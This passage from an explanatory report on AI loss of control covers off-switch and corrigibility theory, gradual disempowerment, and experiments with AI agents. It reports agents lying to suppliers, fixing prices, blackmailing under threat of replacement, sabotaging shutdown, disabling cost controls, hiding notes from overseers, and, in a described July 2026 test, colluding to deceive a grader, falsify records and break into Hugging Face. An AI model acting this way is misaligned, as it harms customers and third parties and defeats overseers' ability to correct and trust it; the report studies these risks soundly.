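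The obvious objection is that companies' owners need food. If each firm's AI really served its shareholders, it would warn them about the farmland and spend whatever was necessary to save it. Supporting people might also cost a company too little to make it lose to competitors that don't. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 20% a year, while another of the same size gives people a tenth of that growth and grows by 18%. After 50 years, the first is about 2.3 times as large, but the second still has 30% of their combined business.

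Waiting for people could cost a company much more than their wages. If human approval of every contract cut the second company's growth to 10% a year, its share after 50 years would be about 1%. Boards would have a strong reason to give up oversight while still expecting dividends, but they would then have to trust the software to keep paying. In Critch and Russell's story, the software learned to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating business leaders. Those aims fit shareholders' interests while people are the main customers, but less well once most customers are other machines.

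This answers part of the objection, but it assumes the AI systems have learned the wrong aims. If developers could make them reliably serve their owners, the production web would be a problem of bargaining between companies, and the AI systems might help solve it. People who owned no shares would still need a government to bargain for them.

### Selection among machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows mathematically how a market could move in this direction without anyone intending it. In the model, machines run on a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine's software decides how much of the machine's output goes into new machines and how much into goods for people, and it copies itself onto every new machine.

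Suppose that H machines together produce 9H/(H + 1) units in each round and then wear out. Two machines produce six units. Two of those units replace the machines, leaving four for people, which is the most they can get. Eight machines produce eight units, but replacing the machines uses all eight, so people get nothing even though output is higher.

In the good economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement before it starts making consumer goods. Now suppose a copying error produces some machines that make 1.01 replacements. If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, these mutants needn't spread, because prices can make them unprofitable. Firms then give them less electricity, and they reproduce more slowly. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the mutants get the same electricity as the others and become more common in every round. The only stable outcome is then that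 machines make only more machines.

Surprisingly, Ely and Szentes prove that the same disaster is the only stable outcome whenever buyers observe a machine's behaviour with any error, however small. A machine with a very slight mutation almost never produces a suspicious reading, so the extra copies it makes outweigh the few that people catch.

The theorem leaves open how long this would take. Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 10%, with small errors more common than large ones, and owners scrap the offspring of any machine that reads more than 10% too high. In a simple version of this model,* a machine that makes 1% too many copies is caught about once in 200 times. Its descendants grow in number by about 0.5% per round and double after 140 rounds. If the maximum error is 1% instead, the fastest-spreading mutants need about 14,000 rounds to double. Ten times the precision makes the drift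 about a hundred times slower, which could effectively stop it if each round takes a year.

The model also leaves out some obvious defences. In the model, people can't edit the machines' software, but the plant's owners could reinstall a clean copy every month. People in the model control the electricity, but each firm and consumer only responds to market prices, so they can't jointly decide to cut off machines that produce nothing useful. Ely and Szentes give a good reason not to rely on prices alone, but their result doesn't cover an economy with inspectors and governments.

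### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from markets to society as a whole. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn most of the money. If machines did the work, people might not earn most of the money, and companies might not make what people want.

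Kulveit and colleagues think governments depend on people in a similar way. States needed educated workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to respond to its citizens, even if it still held elections. Culture could change too, as AI systems produced more of what people read and watched and became their advisers and companions.

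In the milder outcome, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. Market prices then reflect the 100-against-500 calculation, even though no AI set out to make it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the different losses to reinforce one another, because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

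Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. Fear of mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new laws or political upheaval well before machines could replace everyone.

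The objection is strong against any claim that the decline is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture, but they don't measure how strong this tendency is. Resistance would also work best early, because workers can stop a factory by going on strike only while it still needs them. Even ten workers who do the last 5% of the work can stop the whole plant. Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions, so he isn't suggesting that the outcome would be peaceful.

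*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to whether states, institutions, individuals, an AI or nobody intended it. In its unintentional story, robots become common and people befriend them. Legislatures grant the robots rights, and they come to outnumber human workers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and most people starve. Machines also kill some violent protesters, but nobody aims to wipe people out.

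Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Their timetable has humanoid robots commonplace from 2027, which looks much too early given how little current ones can do. The story also depends on governments making several bad decisions while people still hold most of the votes. The most important is letting robots vote, because a factory could produce new voters far faster than people can raise children. Voting rights would also go well beyond the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs.

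## Whether people could still stop it

The last of the seven claims is that nobody can stop the plant AI. At the start of the story, anyone with a key to the server room could stop it. Whether people still can a few years later depends on what they notice, what they can do about it, how quickly they act, and whether the AI has any reason to let them stop it.

### What control consists of

Losing control of an AI usually means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set plausible goals, ones that won't come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a town could lose control of its water supply because the plant AI pumps too much, even though the factory's owners could still switch the AI off. The definition is also less demanding in one respect, because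 the owners can control the factory without approving every machine setting, just as a shepherd can control a flock without controlling each sheep.

To keep control, people have to notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, and each of these steps can fail. Owners who track only the number of clips made will learn about injuries from insurance claims months later. A danger can also be detected without leading to a good decision. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before it struck and killed her, but it never classified her accurately or predicted her path. Even a sound intervention can be in the wrong place. France's Maginot Line would have worked where it stood, but the German army went around it through Belgium.

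People also need to be able to keep up with the number of problems they face. If the plant AI sent a manager 500 decisions a day to approve, and each took two minutes, she would need nearly 17 hours. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. They suggest limiting what the AI can do without further authorisation and having people focus on the decisions with the largest consequences. If that left 20 decisions a day, the manager would have 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

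Suppose the plant AI makes a mistake that becomes irreversible after ten days. The owners read a report once a week, need four days to call a meeting and take another day to stop the machines. In the worst case, they stop them on day 12, two days too late. An automatic limit on water use could halt the pumps on the first day, before anyone understood the problem. Software updates create a similar lag. If the developer releases a new version every month and the owners need three months to test one, they will always be running untested software, unless they delay the updates or their existing restrictions cover whatever has changed.

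An off switch works well when people know which machine is causing the harm and can stop it without causing greater harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping one component may not stop the process it belongs to. If the factory's AI has ordered too much steel, the mills' software will keep filling the order after the factory's computers are off.

### The off-switch game

So far, the plant AI has not interfered with any attempt to stop it. But an AI that values only clips has a reason to interfere, because it can expect fewer clips if it is switched off. Turner and colleagues' theorem extends this reasoning to most possible goals, although *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can learn little about how a particular agent will behave from what is true of most rearrangements of its values.

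In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a design that would give an AI a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

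Suppose the plant AI worked this way and was considering running the machines all night. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth +40 to people, because they need the clips, and a 40% chance that it is worth −60, because the noise would keep the town awake. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−60) = 0

on average, the same as switching itself off. If it asks a well-informed manager, she will allow the plan when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so asking is worth

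0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24.

The AI therefore does better by asking her and by keeping the switch working so that her veto takes effect. It gains only from the information in her decision, so if she decided by tossing a coin, asking would gain it nothing on average.

A plant AI that is certain only clips count has no such reason. Suppose running all night would make 50 million extra clips, and the AI sees a 40% chance that the manager would veto the plan. It might learn from a veto that the plan would disturb the town's sleep, but that wouldn't help it make more clips. Asking her would yield 30 million extra clips on average, while going ahead without asking would yield 50 million.

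The 2023 paper *Human Control* uses a single shutdown instruction as its test case, although a factory involves far more than one yes-or-no decision. It does so on the grounds that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down.

### Human error

The manager in the example never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice with some fixed probability, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan is still worth +40 and a bad one −60. The table shows how high her error rate can be before the AI would do better by acting without her.

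| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a manager who never errs | Error rate above which acting at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 24 | 50% |
| 90% | 30 | 36 | 14% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0% |

An AI that is 60% confident should ask even a fairly careless manager, but one that is 99% confident should bypass her if she is wrong one time in 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the last row's result in general, showing that a robot that is certain what people want will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the human is fallible, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

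Sometimes an AI is right to bypass a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a very capable AI might see its owners in much the same way, and it might be wrong about how well it understands what they want.

The AI's uncertainty would also tend to shrink as it learned more about people, moving it down the table. Designers could keep it less certain than the evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a plant AI has thousands of possible actions. They also note that the robot in their model can learn what people want only from the human's decision. An AI with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, learn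 more, and then decide for itself.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI can misunderstand a human even when she is right. In one of his examples, an assistant is 90% sure that its user, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. Booking it at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if the assistant is certain to understand her answer. If it had even a 2% chance of mistaking yes for no or no for yes, it would do better by booking without asking.

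Neth also objects that the AI might not value learning. The argument for asking resembles a theorem that Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, published in 1967. Good showed that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off, provided the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead it. A realistic AI also can't be certain of revising its beliefs correctly, because the exact calculation is often too demanding for any computer. Neth's argument shows that the guarantee fails for such systems, not that they would usually refuse to ask.

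Giving people more information doesn't always help either. Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that limited communication between the human and the AI can make the AI defer less, even though communication never lowers the result they can expect together. The 2024 version shows that informing the human better can have the same effect. Suppose a manager who knows nothing about the machines approves every proposal, so the AI loses nothing by asking. She then gets a temperature gauge and starts vetoing work on hot machines. She is usually right, but when the AI knows that heat won't harm a job, it does better by going ahead without her.

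The game also assumes that the AI's goal is to benefit people, but nobody gave the plant AI that goal. Even a good goal might not be enough. *The Veto Variable* considers an AI that is sure it knows what is good for people and sure it can bring it about. Such an AI has no reason to kill anyone, but it has a reason to manage the few people who could overrule it. If its goal adds up the welfare of 100,000 people and three owners hold the switch, deceiving those three can lower that total by at most 0.003%. The argument weakens if the AI expects to make mistakes that the owners would catch, because their veto is then worth keeping.

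### Corrigibility and indifference

Another approach is to design the AI to accept correction whatever its goal is. Nate Soares and colleagues called this property corrigibility in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four conditions. A corrigible AI tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops, which matters especially for a system that rewrites its own software.

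Soares and colleagues explored making the AI indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its score. Suppose the plant AI expects to make 900 million clips if it keeps running. If its designers credit it with 900 million clips whenever somebody presses the button, it gains nothing by preventing the press. The credit has to be exact. With a credit of 890 million, the AI would gain 10 million by preventing a press, and with 910 million, it would gain 10 million by causing one. Designers could avoid a mismatch by tying the credit to the AI's own forecast.

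A more stubborn weakness is that an indifferent AI has no reason to keep the button working. It would leave the button broken if repairing it used enough wire for 100 clips, and it would leave the button out of its next version if that saved any effort. So indifference can meet the first of the four conditions without meeting the third or fourth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, the 2015 approach produced a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. They attribute this to the robot treating a shutdown like a lightning strike, whereas the robot in their own game treats it as evidence that its plan was bad.

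### Thornley's proposal

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley takes up the narrower problem of designing an AI that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that these requirements are hard to combine. According to one of his theorems, as Thorstad explains it, an AI that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press, given six assumptions, most of them familiar from decision theory. Under the same assumptions, an AI with the opposite preference will try to cause a press.

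Thornley proposes giving the AI incomplete preferences. Decision theorists usually assume that an agent comparing two outcomes either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. But someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference, and still have none if the law career paid an extra $100 a year, whereas someone exactly indifferent would then choose law. Under Thornley's proposal, the plant AI would have no preference between shutting down early and running for longer, but would still prefer more clips to fewer when the running time is the same.

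Suppose the owners have a 50% chance of pressing the button after a month. The plant AI would have made 7 million clips by then, or 90 million if it ran for the whole year. By interfering, it could cut the chance that they press the button to 10%, but it would make 1 million fewer clips whether or not they pressed it.

| | Clips if it stops after a month | Clips if it runs all year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
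| Leave the button alone | 7 million | 90 million | 48.5 million |
| Interfere | 6 million | 89 million | 80.7 million |

An AI that maximises the average would interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley's AI only compares runs of the same length. Interfering lowers the result from 7 million to 6 million in a short run and from 90 million to 89 million in a long one, so this AI leaves the button alone.

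The proposal works only if the AI has to give up something to interfere. Otherwise, neither option would be better and the AI might choose either. The missing preference could also make the AI less useful. For example, if a fire in the server room counted as an early shutdown, the AI wouldn't give up a single clip to prevent it. Thorstad argues that solutions developed for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of performance, and that people should know how serious the problem is before they accept that loss. Developers would also need a training method that reliably gave a very capable model these preferences.

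*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches by attaching a shutdown instruction to each action in a game where the AI tries to satisfy human preferences. It requires preferences about the actions and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other.

Thorstad himself doubts that the theorems establish as much as they seem to. His dog wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but drops them when he asks. An AI might similarly prefer to go on working unless somebody asks it to stop. Thorstad also argues that resistance to shutdown matters most when continuing would lead to catastrophe, which would give an AI that cared about people at all a reason to stop. This is a good objection to treating every AI as a threat, but it applies less to the plant AI, because a catastrophe for people would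 not set back its goal once it can manage without them. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gives real models a preference like the dog's, and some current models have kept working after being told to let themselves be shut down.

### Two views of the contest

An AI that resisted shutdown would be a limited problem if people could overrule it, but Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that they might not be able to. He used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one project or system dominate the world. An AI that went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks might gain such an advantage before governments understood what was happening.

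The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, holds a similar view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that nothing about reaching human level would slow AI progress. Within a year, AI for the board game Go went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting more chips. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

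The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. They expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In the meantime, companies and governments can use ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power matters more than intelligence, and that people can keep power by deciding what AI systems are allowed to do.

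Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to the shop to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the clips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody gave it a more important job. The factory's owners would likewise have seen the plant AI handle small decisions before they trusted it with large ones.

The two sides disagree partly about how fast the AI would improve. If the plant AI's ability, on some measure, doubled every four months, it would be about 1.7 times as capable each time its owners did a three-monthly review. If it doubled every week, it would be more than 8,000 times as capable by the next review, and what the owners had learned from the last one would be of little use. Fast progress in Go is weak evidence for the second case, because a Go program can play millions of practice games against itself and find out at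 once who won, while a factory AI has to wait for steel to arrive and customers to pay.

However, AI research could progress quickly even if factories adopt AI slowly. An AI company can use a new model in its own work before any customer has tried it, without having to persuade a cautious hospital or rebuild a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for the few companies where a rapid acceleration would begin.

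Their argument about the shopping robot also assumes that a system's behaviour in small jobs predicts its behaviour in large ones. That is reasonable for a clumsy system that takes its instructions too literally, but not for the kind Bostrom worried about, which cooperates only while it has to. Whether people could stop a system therefore depends a good deal on whether they can find out what goal it is pursuing, not just what it has done so far.

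Companies and governments can also keep information from one another. Ordinary safeguards depend on someone outside a company knowing there is something to inspect. In an opinion article for the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah warns that oversight will stay fragmented and reactive if corporate secrecy or national security hides the development of the most advanced models.

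Physical dependence currently favours Narayanan and Kapoor. As long as AI systems need human labour, people who agreed to stop one could withdraw it.

But people can also come to depend on AI. Suppose stopping the plant AI for a day would cost $200,000, because nobody at the factory remembers how to schedule the machines by hand. The owners see a warning sign that has a 5% chance of being serious, in which case carrying on would cost them $2 million. The expected loss from carrying on is only $100,000, so they leave the AI running. If they had kept trained staff and a manual schedule, so that stopping for a day cost only $20,000, they would switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend this kind of fallback because an organisation can keep the legal right to stop a system long after it has lost any practical way to work without it.

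The number of rival systems matters because one of them would have to get far ahead of the others to gain a decisive advantage. If ten companies had AIs of similar ability, the other nine could help people detect and resist one that got out of control. They would help less if all ten ran the same underlying model, since the others would probably share any fault in one. Competition also discourages companies from being the first to stop, and Ohemeng-Boamah sees the same pressure on governments that fear falling behind other powers.

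## What current AI agents do with a narrow goal

Nobody has built a plant AI, but researchers have put AI agents in charge of small businesses, given them scores to raise and recorded what they did to raise them. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The early agents mostly failed through incompetence, while some later ones made good money by lying.

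### Keeping a shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how a language model runs a simulated vending machine, with a second AI standing in for a physical worker. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it couldn't get its products into the machine. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to executives about an imminent collapse, and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent an emergency complaint about unauthorised charges.

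In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, tried the same thing with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They instructed a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (quoted in Willison, *Project Vend*). Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss after employees goaded it. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to be worth hiring.

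Claudius sold tungsten at a loss to please a customer, which a strict profit-maximiser wouldn't do. It behaved more like an assistant that also had a shop to run, which suggests that the instruction to make a profit influenced it less than its earlier training did. The same might happen in a factory that rents a general model and puts its production target in the prompt. But this evidence comes from one shop, and some of its customers were trying to trick Claudius.

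The second phase used stronger models and better tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, although people could still manipulate the shopkeeper and it still ran into legal problems.

### Profit at other people's expense

The second version of Vending-Bench is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts a run with $500, operates the business for a simulated year, and has to deal with hostile suppliers. Its score is the average over five runs.

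Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the business magazine Inc. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 had fixed prices, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and lied to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. The refund was less than 0.05% of the year's profit, but every dollar counts towards the final balance.

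In another version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers, sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock, and organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3.

Newer models have not become steadily more or less honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found price-fixing but no other misconduct, and less price-fixing than in earlier models. Claude Fable 5 then lied to suppliers, as earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's plan to sell stock to a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

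Claude Opus 5 set a record in a vending machine simulation, with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented rival bids to pressure suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It also broke 11 agreements with other agents, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. The deception in that contest began when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and immediately undercut them.

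These runs are the closest match to the plant AI's commercial behaviour. The target was a bank balance, and control over a competitor's supplies served it just as owning a steel mill would serve the plant AI's target. But the models recognised the setting as a simulation, so they may have treated it as a game in which lying is allowed, as an otherwise honest person might bluff at poker. Andon Labs' co-founder still takes the results as a reason not to let models run real businesses without human supervision. That seems right even if the models were only playing, because an owner could not easily tell whether an agent would treat a real market as another game.

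It is also unclear how much of the money came from lying. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but it might have earned less even if it had lied as much as they did. At its highest effort setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory of earlier events more than twice as often. It also did badly on an unrelated test.

A record balance in one simulation doesn't show that agents can run a business in general. *AutoVend* (October 2026) gives an agent a network of vending machines and charges it for each restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple program with fixed rules for managing stock. The factory's owners might therefore do better with an ordinary scheduling program than with the plant AI in its early months.

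### Losing sight of all but one objective

A vending business starts with a narrow target, whereas *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested what models do when the target includes everything that matters. It ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple text simulations. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps and received a separate score for each objective after every step.

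In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity close to a set level. It earned one point for each unit it consumed, but lost 110 points at every step when the level was 11 units too high. In another, it had ten units per step to divide between two stocks, which started at 110 and 120. Adding all ten to the smaller stock earned about 8.7 points and made the two equal. Adding them to the larger stock earned about 8.0 points, followed by a 9-point penalty for the imbalance.

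In many trials, the models behaved sensibly for dozens of steps, then began pushing one quantity ever higher or concentrating on one objective and neglecting the other, even after the penalties outweighed the gains. The plant AI in the 90-unit example sacrificed safety because safety earned it nothing, but the models in BioBlue neglected an objective that did count, so writing a complete target would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

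Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the models resembled runaway optimisers, but a real optimiser would have scored higher. They also suggest a less dramatic explanation, that a model reading a long record of its own actions tends to repeat them. A model that consumed a little more than necessary for several steps would then keep doing so because the record shows that pattern. GPT-4o mini's behaviour in a third simulation fits this explanation better than it fits runaway optimisation. The model let a renewable resource grow to its maximum and then harvested too little, often falling into an unnecessary repeating pattern. The researchers found most of these patterns by reading the logs themselves, and both models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence about the agents that companies use today.

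### When a person or a rule is in the way

The plant AI becomes most dangerous when somebody tries to stop it. Two experiments from 2025 put language models in a similar position. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* placed models in fictional companies, in some cases under threat of replacement, and found that they sometimes used blackmail or leaked confidential information. Palisade Research gave models simple math tasks and found that some often sabotaged attempts to shut them down.

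*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) discusses why such results are hard to interpret. The models may have been protecting themselves so they could finish their work, as the argument for instrumental convergence predicts. But they may also have been unsure what their instructions required. If a manager tells an agent to finish every problem and then mentions that the computer is about to shut down, the agent has to guess whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown matters more. A follow-up analysis of the shutdown experiments found that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording could explain much of the sabotage.

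The models may instead have been role-playing. An AI that learns it will be replaced and blackmails someone is a familiar story, and language models are good at continuing stories. In Anthropic's experiments, the models' behaviour also changed depending on whether they believed the situation was real.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) claims that some models have a genuine survival instinct. Agents in a simulated world were told to travel north, and nearly all of them did when the way was safe. When a lethal poison zone lay in between, four smaller models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed the task only a third of the time. Three larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, went through the poison every time. If anything, this counts against the story of the plant AI, which protects itself because survival helps it reach its goal,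 since the smaller models gave up the goal to survive while the larger ones risked their survival to pursue it. The study also notes that some models may have treated the task as a strategic game.

Other tests look only at what models write. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) uses 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown and avoiding monitoring. It adds to each prompt a short sentence that either encourages or forbids such behaviour, and another model judges whether the answer proposes or endorses it. This can show how easily a user could steer the answers, but not what an agent would do with real tools and a job to finish.

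Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by testing agents on ordinary office computing. The agents had written policies, an approved way to do each job and a tempting shortcut. A program checked what the agents did, so the result didn't depend on the agents' own explanations. Four of the seven tasks illustrate this setup.

| The agent's job | Approved route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
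| Keep an online service running on a tight budget | Scale the service and request an extension | Take another team's credits without approval |
| Save a model's training run before a cost limit ends it | Save a copy and request more time | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
| Finish some analyses before a virtual computer closes | Submit them in time or request an extension | Tamper with the controls to keep the computer running |
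| Answer support requests and hand over to the next shift | Use the official handover queue | Hide notes for its own future sessions |

Ten models each attempted eight versions of seven tasks, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these, and the other eight models took the shortcut in about 2% of their runs. Two of the eight versions allowed the shortcut, so the 5.1% is not purely a rate of disobedience.

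Shortcuts increased most when the approved route didn't work. They were then 15.7 percentage points more common than in the basic version, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. A model that valued its own continuation or another team's credits for their own sake would have had much the same reason to take shortcuts when the approved route worked. The increase when it failed therefore suggests that excessive determination to complete a task probably explains some of the cases. It may not explain the rest, because models also took shortcuts when the approved route was open. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause.

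The risk from a 2% rate depends on how often agents face such dilemmas. If each case were independent, an agent that faced 100 of them would have about an 87% chance of taking at least one shortcut. A company that runs thousands of agents at once should expect some of them to break the rules nearly every day.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent was given a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which would prove that the attack had worked. Under the instructions, using any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. It left off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests about hacking.

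Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as specified. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Some agents with impossible tasks searched their surroundings for another way to pass, and found that they could leave notes for one another in a system meant for installing software. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

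METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

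Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI had not set one up.

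The agents divided the work among themselves. Some tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, while others looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions or interfere with the grading. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but might teach the group something.

Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold clues about the grader. They found login details left exposed on the internet, and on 11 July they broke into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the message board. They reached private data and downloaded code before most of them stopped running early on 12 July. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

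OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Agents had started leaving one another notes during training in May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about an earlier round of the same test, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, so OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. It next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

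### Why the agents joined

OpenAI says the agents wanted to get solutions to their tasks from Hugging Face, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. METR's explanation fits better, since the agents could already calculate every flag and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. However, in the first days some agents did search for material about their tasks, so OpenAI's account may describe how the interest in Hugging Face began.

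Both reports trace the attack to the agents' attempts to pass the test or cheat on it. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR calls another agent's conduct "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive", because that agent used stolen login details to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-sounding description. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help them cheat and because they were inclined to help one another.

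The agents were also willing to deceive. At least a fifth of those METR studied expressed interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications, mostly tests of the method. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic grader and showed no interest in fooling people. This is somewhat reassuring, but a method that deceives a grader could also deceive an investigator.

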